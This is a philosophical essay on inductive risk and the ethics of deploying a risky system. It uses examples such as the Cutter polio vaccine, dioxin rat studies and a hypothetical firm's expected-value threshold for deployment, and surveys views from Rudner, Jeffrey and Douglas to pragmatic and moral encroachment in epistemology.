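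Suppose the tests support a credence of 0.99 that the lot is good, a vet needs at least 0.9 to inoculate a monkey, and a physician needs at least 0.9999 to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the physician will use a vaccine she should have refused, and if he rejects it, the vet will refuse a vaccine he should have used. Always applying the strictest standard would give the wrong answer for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report 0.99 to both and let each decide. He thinks this is even more important for scientific laws, which bear on so many different decisions that it makes no sense to speak of a single degree of harm from accepting one by mistake.

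Rudner could answer that a scientist may accept the vaccine for monkeys without accepting it for children, much as Bratman later allowed acceptance to vary with context. Jeffrey leaves room for this, since he says the scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use. For a single use, the two approaches may lead to the same choice. A committee that accepts a lot only when its credence that the lot is safe passes a threshold set by the stakes will release the same lots as one that calculates expected values with those stakes. Afterwards, only the second committee still includes the possibility of a bad lot in its calculations.

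### The Cutter incident

Jeffrey's paper appeared in July 1956, fifteen months after American children received polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories that contained live virus. According to the historical review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, several batches had passed mandatory safety tests before release.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that roughly 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine in mid-April 1955 and that about 120,000 doses were contaminated. At least 220,000 people were exposed to the virus, including 100,000 who had not been vaccinated but lived with children who had. This caused 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths. Doctors in Idaho had typically seen 11 cases of polio between April and June in the preceding years. In the same months of 1955 there were 88, of which 84 were associated with the vaccine.

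Other accounts also give ten deaths but differ on the lesser harms. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports 70,000 mild cases and 200 children permanently disabled, while *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* reports 40,000 cases of polio and 200 children with varying degrees of paralysis. The figure of 164 may be lower than 200 partly because it counts only severe paralysis.

The deaths do not by themselves show that releasing the vaccine was unreasonable. Polio was killing and paralysing children before 1955, and a decision can be reasonable on the evidence and still turn out badly. Treanor (2006), reviewing Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, lists among the causes an inactivation procedure that the manufacturers did not completely understand. This is a stronger reason to question the decision than the deaths are. If Treanor is right, a scientist who followed Jeffrey's advice and reported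 a probability that the vaccine was safe might have reported one that was far too high, and a physician who weighed the stakes perfectly would still have used the vaccine.

The incident also raises the question of whose stakes count. Jeffrey's physician decides whether to inoculate a child using the values "peculiar to his problem", which seem to be the value of protecting this child and the harm of infecting her. But a live virus can spread to her family. Physicians who considered only their own patients would have left out 100,000 of the 220,000 people exposed.

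### The threshold for deployment

Jeffrey illustrates his decision rule with a skater on Lake Carnegie. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to be thick enough as not, and he would enjoy an afternoon's skating as much as he would dislike a soaking. If we count the skating as +1 and the soaking as −1, and weight them 4 to 1, trying the ice scores 4 − 1 = 3 and staying off it scores 0, so he should skate. Jeffrey calls the rule of choosing the act with the greatest expected value the Bayes criterion. He adds that, to choose between two acts, we only need to know how much better or worse one would be than the other in each possible state of the world, not how good each outcome is on an absolute scale.

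The rule for deployment follows from this. Let *p* be the credence that the system is safe, *b* the net benefit of deploying it rather than withholding it if it is safe, and *c* the net loss from deploying it if it is not.

| | System is safe (credence *p*) | System is not safe (credence 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | *b* | −*c* |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of deploying is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected value of withholding is 0. Deploying is therefore better if

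*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Adding *pc* to both sides gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, so the firm should deploy if

***p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)**.

For the skater, *b* and *c* are equal, so the threshold is 0.5, and his credence of 0.8 is more than enough. For the firm, *c* is 1,000 lives. Suppose that the system will save two lives on balance if it is safe. The threshold is

1,000/(2 + 1,000) ≈ 0.998,

and the firm's credence of 0.999 exceeds it, so it should deploy. The expected gain is 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.998, or almost one life. If the system will save only half a life on average (for example, because it has an even chance of saving one person), the threshold is

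1,000/(0.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9995,

and the firm should not deploy. The expected result would be 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ −0.5, a loss of half a life. The evidence for the system's safety is the same in both cases. With a credence of 0.999, the benefit at which the firm should be indifferent is just over one life.

Equivalently, the odds that the system is safe must be greater than *c*/*b*. The firm's odds are 999 to 1. It needs more than 500 to 1 if the system will save two lives, and more than 2,000 to 1 if the system will save half a life.

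Both *b* and *c* must be net figures. In an earlier version of the example, the system prevented four deaths whether or not it had the defect, so *b* is 4, *c* is 1,000 − 4 = 996, and the threshold is 996/1,000 = 0.996. This agrees with the earlier finding that the firm breaks even when the probability of a defect is 0.004.

### What it costs to withhold

On this view, withholding a system also carries an expected loss. If the system would save two lives and the firm shelves it because 99.9% confidence does not seem enough, the expected loss is 0.998 lives. The loss is larger for more useful systems. A vaccine that would save fifty lives if safe, and kill a thousand people if not, has a threshold of 1,000/1,050 ≈ 0.952. A regulator who is 99.9% confident in that vaccine but insists on 99.99% gives up 0.999 × 50 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 48.95 expected lives for as long as the vaccine is off the market.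 Families of people killed by a defective vaccine can often name the cause, but nobody can identify the people a withheld vaccine would have saved. This may explain why officials fear one error more than the other, although the rule gives deaths from both errors equal weight.

Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The rule can reflect this view by increasing *c*. If we count each death the system causes as twice as bad as one it would have prevented, *c* becomes 2,000, and the threshold for a system that saves two lives rises from 0.998 to 2,000/2,002 ≈ 0.999001. The firm's credence of 0.999 now falls just short. A modest change in moral weighting can therefore reverse the decision, and the firm cannot determine the right weighting by testing the system.

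Even when the threshold is high, the firm can run more tests instead of giving up on the system. These may raise its credence or reveal the defect. The table above has no row for testing, and adding one would mean comparing the value of the information with the lives lost during the delay.

### Whether stating a probability is already an acceptance

Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* has thereby accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, so does determining a probability.

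Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. This is plausible for someone who is only making up her own mind. The skater can be four times as confident in thick ice as in thin without having accepted any proposition about his confidence. But Jeffrey wants the scientist to tell other people the probability, so she has to decide when she has done enough work to report it. He admits that Rudner's objection is weighty, and that his own view presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability, would be very hard to put into practice and looks nothing like ordinary science. A textbook on electrodynamics, for example, lists Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. He says these difficulties may be fatal to his view, but they would not show that scientists accept hypotheses.

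In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is faulty, but tries to repair his reply about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. The firm's case suggests how a value judgement might enter when a scientist reports a private credence publicly. Suppose that she puts the chance of a defect at 0.0003, but the regulator's form offers only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If the system would save half a life, the firm should deploy it only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.0005, so reporting 1 in 1,000 will keep the system off the market and reporting 1 in 10,000 will release it. She can't choose between them on the evidence alone, and she would be foolish to ignore the consequences. A form with more options would help in this case, but any report has to round the probability at some point.

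### Accepting as true and acting on it

Isaac Levi rejected both positions in *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960). According to Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982), Levi thought that giving up acceptance to keep values out of science was "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Levi argued that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it for a particular purpose. A person can accept a hypothesis without having a practical aim.

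Levi granted that a scientist needs some minimum probability before accepting a hypothesis. But he denied that her own preferences, or those of her employer, must determine that minimum. It might come from rules of inference she is already committed to as a scientist. In the 1960 paper he left open whether those rules would give every investigator the same minimum.

Audi develops the point with Rudner's own example. A scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic and hope it will one day be widely used, yet refuse to support its general use until it has been tested further. She believes the evidence only just justifies accepting the hypothesis. Audi thinks she would still act on the hypothesis in some ways, because she might take the drug herself in an emergency and will probably argue that it deserves further study.

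Audi takes scientific acceptance to include belief, so he is not using the word in Cohen's sense. In the terms of the firm's argument, his scientist believes that the drug is safe but declines to use its safety as a premise in deciding whether to market it. Rudner's argument therefore still applies where it matters most for deployment. Daniel Steel makes a similar point in *Acceptance, Values, and Inductive Risk* (2013). Critics had objected that the argument from inductive risk treats accepting a hypothesis as a kind of behaviour, and he replies that it also works with Cohen's account of acceptance. Levi may well be right that scientists can decide what is true without considering the consequences of error, but planners cannot ignore those consequences when they decide what to take for granted in releasing a drug.

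Douglas doubts that scientists can keep the two so far apart in public. People treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and often act on it. A toxicologist who announces that a drug is harmless can foresee that doctors will prescribe it. Douglas holds her responsible, like anyone else, for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong.

### Value judgements inside the evidence

Douglas's main objection to a division of labour like Jeffrey's is that scientists make value judgements long before they have a probability to report. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a class of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. An experiment can produce a false positive, which makes dioxins look more dangerous than they are and leads to excessive regulation, or a false negative, which leaves the public with too little protection. Researchers who set a stricter standard of statistical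 significance will get fewer false positives and more false negatives. They can reduce both only by improving the experiment, for example by using more animals, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Douglas finds the same problem in how scientists read data. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules partly because of the 1990 count.

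Pathologists have to decide whether a borderline growth in a rat's liver counts as cancer. If they call all such growths benign, they will tend to understate the danger of dioxin, and if they call them all malignant, they will tend to overstate it. Ideally they would not know which rats had received dioxin, so that their leanings would affect all the groups equally. But at the two higher doses the livers also showed signs of acute poisoning, which a pathologist would recognise, and most of the borderline cases came from those groups.

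Interpreting the results also involves choosing whether to assume that dioxin has a safe threshold. Rats given the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none, which might mean that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. But with only about 50 rats in each group, the study could not detect an extra 1% getting cancer, which would be half a rat on average. In a population of a million, the same 1% would be 10,000 people. Countries that assumed a safe threshold permitted about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

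Douglas insists that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it. The consequences of error help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not themselves evidence. They also do not matter when there is almost no chance of a mistake, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside the research.

Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and other defenders of Rudner's conclusion have not refuted either Jeffrey or Levi. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object to Douglas's use of significance levels. They say these levels help researchers decide whether an experiment has found a real difference, but accepting a scientific theory takes much more than one such result. They add that bringing in social values would make matters worse, because scientists who disagree about those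 values have no shared way of settling the disagreement. This is a serious worry about science in the long run, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to set a dioxin limit this year from one set of slides.

Jeffrey could say that each pathologist should give a probability that each growth is malignant, and that a statistician should carry those probabilities through to the final estimate. Nobody would then have to classify a doubtful growth as malignant or benign. But the regulators received counts, and anyone who calculates a probability of harm from a count relies on the judgements that produced it. Similarly, before anyone could calculate the firm's figure of 0.999, engineers had to decide which odd test results were failures and which were faults in the equipment.

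### Hedged findings

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks that scientists can avoid most of these choices by claiming less. Douglas's researchers face a dilemma only if they have to give a plain answer, such as that dioxin is safe below a certain dose. They could instead report how the answer varies with the assumptions. For the rat study, they could apply the models with and without a threshold to each of the three tumour counts and publish all six results. Scientists can also make their claims conditional ("if we accept this rate of error, then ...") or say only that some outcome is possible. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require them to express their uncertainty as a probability.

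Douglas has replied that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist must still judge that it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the facts everyone takes for granted when making decisions, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. At the extreme, they can say they do not know. He cites Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

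Betz wants this because, if experts build their own values into their findings, a handful of people help set society's goals without democratic authority. He imagines a frank scientist who tells politicians what might happen under each policy and lets them decide how risk-averse to be. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging on related grounds. It proposes that a scientific claim should count in public justification only if it can be justified by shared standards, which favours hedging when the unhedged claim relies on standards that many people reject.

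Hedging makes the firm's report more honest, but it also makes the decision harder. The break-even chance of a defect for a system that saves two lives is about 0.002. If the scientists will give only the earlier range of 0.0005 to 0.01, that threshold falls inside the range, and the firm cannot apply the rule until someone chooses a figure.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing without probabilities, by minimising the greatest possible loss. Under this rule, the firm should withhold the system, because deploying it could at worst kill a thousand people, while withholding it could at worst mean failing to save two. This holds as long as a defect remains possible, however strong the evidence against one. Jeffrey thought the rule far too cautious as a general policy, though he allowed that it might sometimes be wise and regretted that nobody could say when.

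Hedging can also lead to deaths if it makes people ignore a warning. Betz acknowledges the concern that politicians may make worse decisions when advice is too nuanced, but says that those who raise it have not given detailed evidence. Even so, a scientist who suspects a defect may have to think about what her readers will do when she chooses between "it is possible that" and "it is likely that".

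### Who sets the benefit and the loss

If scientists leave the value judgements to someone else, that person or body must supply *b* and *c*. Betz thinks a body with democratic authority should do this, while Jeffrey leaves it to each person making a decision. Jeffrey's approach seems right for the skater, who will fall through the ice himself if he is wrong. But a firm that supplies its own *b* and *c* will weigh only its own gains and losses unless something makes it consider other people's.

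Suppose the firm will make £10 million if the system is safe. If the system is defective, the firm will pay £1 million for each of 1,000 deaths, or £1 billion. Its threshold for deploying is 1,000/(10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.990, so with a credence of 0.999 that the system is safe, it will deploy even if the system saves nobody. If the law limits its liability to £90 million, the threshold falls to 90/(10 + 90) = 0.9, although the danger to the public has not changed.

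If only lives count, a system that saves nobody has a threshold of 1,000/1,000 = 1, so only certainty would justify deploying it. That is too strict, because people reasonably run small risks for convenience and pleasure. Someone has to compare those benefits with lives. At a credence of 0.999, the firm needs a total benefit worth about one life. If a million people share that benefit, each must get about as much good from the system as from avoiding a 1 in a million risk of death. The firm's engineers know no better than anyone else whether they would.

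Sometimes nobody now involved in a decision chose the values behind it. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, gives the example of a hospital technician who follows standard procedures for testing blood without knowing how they balance one kind of error against another. The balance reflects the values of an institution, or of experts who set the standard long ago. If circumstances have changed since then, people may be living with risks they would reject if someone explained them. An engineer who releases a system because it meets the industry's customary failure rate may be in the same position as the technician. Asking her to examine her own values will not help much if a committee made the relevant choice long ago.

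Even when an impartial person who counts everyone's interests applies the rule, it leaves out how benefits and risks are distributed, because *b* and *c* are totals. Suppose that the two people whom the system would save are among the million exposed to the defect, and that nobody knows in advance who they are. Each person then has about a 2 in a million chance of being saved and a 1 in a million chance of being killed, so deployment improves everyone's prospects. If the two people instead live in another country and the million get nothing, *p*, *b*, *c* and the threshold stay the same, but a million people are now at risk for somebody else's benefit. The rule does not represent individual claims, so it cannot settle whether each of them has a valid complaint regardless of the totals.

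### The missing term for consent

The rule also gives the same answer whether the million people have agreed to the risk, refused it or never heard of it. The firm could try to include their wishes by counting their anger at being overruled as part of the loss. But a large enough benefit could then outweigh a unanimous refusal, and the firm could avoid that part of the loss by keeping the risk secret, just as the man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper causes no anger if the sleeper never finds out.

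A defender of the rule may say that consent matters as evidence. If people who understand the risk choose to take it, they probably think the benefit to them is worth it, and their choice is a better guide to *b* and *c* than the firm's guess. That is a good reason to ask them. But on this view, their agreement is useful only as information, and a firm that could predict their answers accurately would not need to ask.

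Douglas treats consent differently. She says that experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, not because it might lead to a false conclusion. A researcher could be certain of her results and still have no right to obtain them that way. Similarly, even if the firm had the right values for *p*, *b* and *c* and comfortably exceeded the threshold, the people exposed to the system could still object that nobody had asked them.

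## Standards of evidence that rise when others may be harmed

Jeffrey let the seriousness of a possible mistake determine what the firm should do, and Rudner let it determine which hypotheses the firm may accept. Some epistemologists think it also affects what the firm knows. On their view, if a firm's evidence is too weak for it to act on "the system is safe", the firm does not know that the system is safe and is not fully justified in believing it, even if the same evidence would have been enough with less at stake. Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment when any practical stakes can make the difference, and moral encroachment when the stakes are moral, such as harm to other people.

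### Acting only on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* (2008) starts from how people criticise one another's decisions. A doctor who uses a needle that he does not know to be safe seems negligent, even if he was very confident or the needle turned out to be safe. They also describe someone who sells a lottery ticket for a cent because it will lose. The lottery has 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000, so the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. His premise has a probability of 0.9999, but he should not reason from it because, on Hawthorne and Stanley's account, he does not know it.

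They propose that when a choice depends on whether a proposition is true, one may treat the proposition as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. A choice depends on a proposition, in their sense, if the best option given that it is true differs from the best option given that it is false. The firm's choice is of this kind because the firm should deploy a safe system and withhold a lethal one.

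The principle governs reasons, so a person can break it and still do the right thing. Suppose an operation might well kill the patient but is worth the risk. A doctor who operates because "the patient will not die" makes the right choice for a bad reason. She could have reasoned from the patient's chances instead, because a person can know that something is likely without knowing that it is true. Likewise, the firm could deploy because it knows that the chance of a defect is 1 in 1,000 and that the benefits are large enough. It would then follow both Jeffrey's advice and Hawthorne and Stanley's principle without using the premise that the system is safe.

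If the firm does know that the system is safe, the principle has a more alarming consequence. Hawthorne and Stanley assign a probability of 1 to whatever a person knows, so the firm should leave the thousand deaths out of its calculation. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of Liz, who knows that she was born in England but would be foolish to stake her home on it to win £1. Hawthorne and Stanley can answer that the high stakes of the bet stop Liz from knowing where she was born. This doesn't help if she stands to lose £3 or win a million-millionth of a penny, because that bet is still a bad one even though little is at stake.

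Brown also denies that knowledge is necessary. A woman checks a timetable online and plans to catch the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but the express happens to run at 12.20 in both. Her belief is true and justified but too lucky to be knowledge, and Brown thinks she was still right to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley would say she broke the norm but has a good excuse. In their own example, a woman reasonably assumes that her husband has died in a war and remarries after five years. He comes back and complains that she should not have remarried without knowing he was dead. His complaint suggests that the victims of a mistake may demand more than reasonable belief, although it may only express how badly the mistake has hurt him.

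### Equal evidence and unequal stakes

In *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, Fantl and McGrath (2014) agree with Clifford that if the shipowner's evidence was not good enough for sending the ship to sea, it was not good enough for his belief either. From this they derive a principle they call Clifford's Link: if you know that *p*, then *p* is warranted enough to justify, in your situation, the actions that *p* suggests.

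The phrase "warranted enough" limits Clifford's Link to faults in the evidence. A thief who knows that a bank has poor security has all the evidence he needs, but the robbery is wrong for other reasons. So Clifford's Link does not imply that a firm may deploy a system whenever it knows the system is safe, since the people affected may have refused it. Hawthorne and Stanley's principle has the same limit. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* points out that their principle concerns epistemic propriety, not moral or prudential propriety.

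Fantl and McGrath then imagine a visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an old three-masted ship is still seaworthy. She believes it, and nothing depends on it for her. They say she knows the ship is seaworthy. But a placard would not justify an owner in sending hundreds of emigrants to sea. By Clifford's Link, an owner with only this evidence would not know that the ship was seaworthy, even though he and the visitor would believe the same true proposition on the same grounds. Their earlier article, *Evidence, pragmatics, and justification* (2002), reached a parallel conclusion about justified belief and rejected evidentialism, the thesis that two people with the same evidence for a proposition must be equally justified in believing it.

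One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting Clifford's Link or by denying that the visitor knows. But for almost anything people take themselves to know, there is some imaginable situation in which too much would depend on it for them to act on it. Anyone who denies the visitor knowledge for this reason must say that people know almost nothing. Fantl and McGrath concede that their conclusion is counterintuitive, so they offer a further argument for the Link.

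Fantl and McGrath imagine a shipowner who tells his son that the ship is seaworthy. The son agrees, and infers that she will return safely from a modest voyage. The owner infers that an inspection would waste money, since it would only confirm what they already believe. The son then asks what reason there is to think so. Fantl and McGrath find this absurd, because the son has just used the ship's seaworthiness as a reason for a different conclusion. But Bratman's climber, who checks a ladder she believes is stable, behaves much like the son. If she is being reasonable, the son's mistake may be only that he did not mention how bad it would be to be wrong.

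Hawthorne and Stanley think that Fantl and McGrath explain the link between knowledge and action backwards. Fantl and McGrath's framework implies that people do not know some propositions because it would be irrational to act on them, while Hawthorne and Stanley hold that acting on them is irrational because people do not know them. If Fantl and McGrath are right, a release committee cannot tell whether it knows the system is safe until it has worked out whether its evidence is good enough to run the risk, and by then it no longer needs to ask what it knows. Hawthorne and Stanley's account would give the committee more guidance, but not if people can lose knowledge just because the stakes rise, since the committee would then still have to consider the stakes first.

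Both accounts draw support from ordinary speech. When a drug might be dangerous, people ask whether scientists *know* that it is safe. Brown replies that people cite all kinds of things in defence of a decision. A cook may defend giving Alison the largest helping of stew by saying that she is training for a marathon, but training for a marathon is neither necessary nor sufficient for deserving the most stew, since someone else might be pregnant or starving.

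### Moral stakes and bribes

Fritz, in *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, extends the argument to moral stakes. A man vaguely remembers parking his car legally four hours ago. If the worst he can expect is a written warning, he may know that the car is legally parked. But suppose a homicidal traffic officer will kill five innocent people if he finds the car parked illegally. Then perhaps the man no longer knows that it is legally parked, even though his memory is no worse.

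One objection is that if moral consequences can affect what someone is justified in believing, bribes should too. Suppose a demon will give $1 million to a good charity if you suspend judgement on whether 2 + 2 = 4. Doing so might be good, but your evidence that 2 + 2 = 4 would still be adequate. Fritz replies that to believe something is to settle a question for later reasoning. Suspending judgement helps the man with the car reason well, because it stops him from assuming that the car is legal when he decides whether to check, whereas the demon's money has nothing to do with how anyone will reason.

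Fritz defends only what he calls moderate moral encroachment, on which the moral features of a person's actions and options affect the standard of evidence. Radical versions hold that the moral badness of a belief itself can affect that standard. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses Sarah Moss's related distinction between a costly belief, which would do significant harm, and a risky one, which would do significant harm only if it were false. The firm's belief that its system is safe is risky but not costly, because it harms nobody if true. The moderate version is therefore enough for moral encroachment to apply to that belief.

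*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* adds that moral stakes can lower the standard of evidence. Black Americans are more likely than others to have their pain ignored and undertreated, so the article argues that people should be more willing to believe them when they say they are in pain. Similar reasoning might apply to users who say a system has hurt them. If ignoring a true report could lead to deaths, the firm might need less evidence to believe there is a defect than to believe there is none.

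### Bolinger on closing a question too early

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020), Renée Jorgensen Bolinger applies the idea to acceptance, and takes no position on whether acceptance and belief are the same attitude. For Bolinger, accepting *p* means removing from one's deliberations the possibility that *p* is false. People have to do this constantly. Someone deciding whether to stop for groceries shouldn't normally consider whether the shop has burned down. But removing a possibility requires adequate justification, and a high probability may not provide it. Suppose 500 people are watching an event and only 25 paid. It is 95% likely that Alfred, one of the 500, did not pay, but a court should not fine him on this evidence alone.

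Evidence for *p* can be adequate in either of two ways. It can make the person "practically adequate" with respect to *p*, meaning that the option with the highest expected value on her present evidence would still have the highest if she were certain of *p*. Her remaining doubt then makes no difference to what she should do, and she may ignore it. Or the evidence can be so strong that she could not easily be mistaken, which high probability alone does not guarantee. If one company owns 90% of a town's buses, a court should not hold it liable for a bus injury on that basis alone, but the court may rely on an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time.

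The downsides in the ranking include moral ones, whether or not the person cares about them. They also include the downsides of later decisions, because someone who has accepted *p* stops looking for evidence against it. Bolinger counts these up to the point where the person could expect to discover her mistake.

When a mistake would harm someone else, a person who accepts *p* without adequate justification makes an epistemic error, because she dismisses a relevant possibility without good enough reason, and a moral one, because she recklessly imposes a risk. She makes both errors even if *p* is true and nobody is harmed. The seriousness of the wrong depends on the gravity of the possible harm, its probability on her evidence, and how far she fell short of a proper inquiry. Bolinger can therefore agree with Clifford that the shipowner did wrong even if his ship arrives safely, without relying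 on Clifford's claim that luck cannot change the quality of an act. The passengers have a complaint because the owner exposed them to an unjustified risk.

### A guest at the Cosmos Club

Bolinger applies this idea mainly to generalisations about demographic groups. On the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member, and nearly all of its many attendants were black, so her assumption that he worked there seemed very probable on her evidence. Some philosophers say the assumption was reasonable and only the act was wrong. Others think this kind of statistical evidence cannot justify such a belief.

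Bolinger argues that the woman should not have accepted that Franklin was an attendant. A single such mistake may do little harm, but race is visible and lasting, so the same people face the same mistake repeatedly, which limits their opportunities and their ability to signal authority or status. Contributing to that pattern is a significant moral harm, while the woman's only benefit was getting her coat a little sooner. On her evidence, waiting for someone in uniform was best, but if she had been certain, giving Franklin the ticket would have been best. She was therefore not practically adequate, and her evidence was not strong enough to make up for it. Bolinger adds that the statistics might not even have justified a high credence, since Franklin belonged to many groups besides the one the woman noticed.

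Whether a person may accept a claim depends partly on whether she will discover a mistake in time. Suppose a guest thinks a man across the room is an attendant and walks over to order a drink. If all attendants wear nameplates that she can read before she speaks to him, the only harm from a mistake would be a short, wasted walk, so she may accept that he is an attendant.

### Extending the account to deployment

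Bolinger writes about judgements of people, so applying her account to the safety of a product extends her argument. Suppose the system's benefits justify deploying it at a credence of 0.999 that it is safe, and a cheap alarm would halve the deaths from a defect. Given the evidence, the firm does best to deploy with the alarm, which saves half a life on average. If it were certain that the system was safe, it would do best to leave out the alarm. So the firm may deploy the system, but it must not accept that the system is safe unless its evidence is strong in Bolinger's other sense. If its planners accept this anyway and leave out the alarm, they recklessly impose a risk on a million people, even if the system never fails.

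During a simulation, the firm may accept that the system is safe if any defect would show up before it could hurt anyone, as with the guest who can read the nameplate in time. Bolinger's point about repeated exposure also seems to apply. If many firms run tests in the same district because permits are easy to get, the residents face one small risk after another. Each firm then has more reason to look for defects than the risk from its own tests alone would give it.

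### The surgeon's notes

In Brown's best-known counterexample, a surgeon examines a patient with a diseased left kidney in the morning and schedules its removal for that afternoon. Before operating, she consults the patient's notes. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse says that of course she does, but that the surgeon shouldn't operate before checking, because it would be terrible to remove the wrong one. If the nurse is right, knowing something is not always enough to justify relying on it.

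A defender of encroachment could say that the surgeon knew in the clinic, stopped knowing at the operating table, and will know again once she reads the notes. Brown objects that someone using the knowledge norm to prove that stakes affect knowledge cannot defend the norm by assuming that they do. The reply also conflicts with the nurse's remark, which sounds natural.

Hawthorne and Stanley could also reply that a surgeon who operated without checking would be reasoning properly on this occasion, but would show a habit likely to cause trouble on others. Brown thinks this reply fails whether or not such trouble could easily arise. If it could, the surgeon could too easily be wrong to know which kidney is diseased. If it is only a remote possibility, the habit is no more a fault than crossing the road when it looks clear. But in Brown's examples of rare disasters, the person with the habit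 is the one who suffers. Suppose a surgeon who never checks is wrong once in 10,000 operations. She might still count as knowing in the other 9,999, but her patients could reasonably object to a habit that saves her a minute and puts them at risk.

Bolinger's test of practical adequacy gives the right result without denying that the surgeon knows. If the surgeon were certain, she should skip the notes, but on her evidence she should read them, so she is not practically adequate. But the surgeon's examination of the patient looks like the strong evidence that, for Bolinger, lets a person discard the possibility of error directly. Bolinger could avoid this problem by requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse. A firm whose engineers had examined the system, instead of relying on failure rates, could then ignore a possible defect only if it showed that the examination was thorough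 enough for what was at stake.

### Ten people and a million

Suppose the firm's system is safe, and its engineers have examined it well enough to know this when little is at stake. It has ten users at first, and then a million people sign up. Each person's risk is still 1 in a million, and the engineers have learned nothing new. It would be surprising if they no longer knew that the system was safe.

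If the only options are to deploy or to withhold, having more users may not change the credence needed to deploy. Suppose a safe system saves two lives per million users. With ten users, the credence needed is 0.01/(0.00002 + 0.01) ≈ 0.998, the same as for a million. Bolinger mentions J. S. Russell's suggestion that any consistent measure of the stakes will depend only on ratios, not on the size of the outcomes. If so, it will not match the ordinary idea that a million lives are a higher stake than ten.

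The number of users matters if a precaution has a fixed cost. Suppose a final test costs £50,000 and is sure to reveal any defect, and we value preventing a death at £2 million. The test is then worth £2 million × 0.000001 = £2 per user.

| | Ten users | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented by the test | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Value of the test | £20 | £2 million |
| Cost of the test | £50,000 | £50,000 |
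| Best plan on the evidence | Deploy without testing | Test first |
| Best plan if certain of safety | Deploy without testing | Deploy without testing |

The firm should pay for the test once it has more than 25,000 users. If knowledge requires practical adequacy, the engineers stop knowing that the system is safe at that point, which could happen because a separate sales team signed another contract. Even with ten users, they would stop knowing it if the price of the test fell to £10.

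Fantl and McGrath accept that a person can lose knowledge when her options or the consequences of error change, and they could point out that people sometimes talk this way. In one of Stanley's cases, a woman says she knows her bank will be open on Saturday because she was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In another version, she has an urgent bill to pay, and when her wife points out that banks change their hours, she says she doesn't know after all. Brown can explain this without saying that the woman has lost her knowledge. With so much at stake, saying "I know it will be open" would suggest that she could rule out a change of hours, so it would be misleading even if true. Brown's explanation also seems to fit the engineers better, since they may never have heard about the new contract.

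### Whether the belief is ever at fault

The rival diagnosis is that the engineers know the system is safe however many people use it, but the firm needs stronger evidence before it may rely on this. Brown holds that the standard for relying on a proposition varies with context and can be lower or higher than knowledge. Baron Reed, replying to Fantl and McGrath in the same volume, also thinks we can explain the intuitions in their cases without making knowledge depend on practical matters. Clifford imagined a shipowner who was certain his ship was safe but still had a duty to have it examined.

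Fantl and McGrath think this excuses people too easily. They quote James Montmarquet, who asks how we can blame tyrants and fanatics for acts that seem justified to them if we cannot blame them for their beliefs. But most such beliefs rest on evidence that is poor by any standard, as did the belief of Clifford's self-deceived shipowner. We can criticise his belief without supposing that the number of passengers changed what he was justified in believing. The careful firm is a better test because it did nothing wrong in forming its belief, so the case for blaming it for that belief is much weaker.

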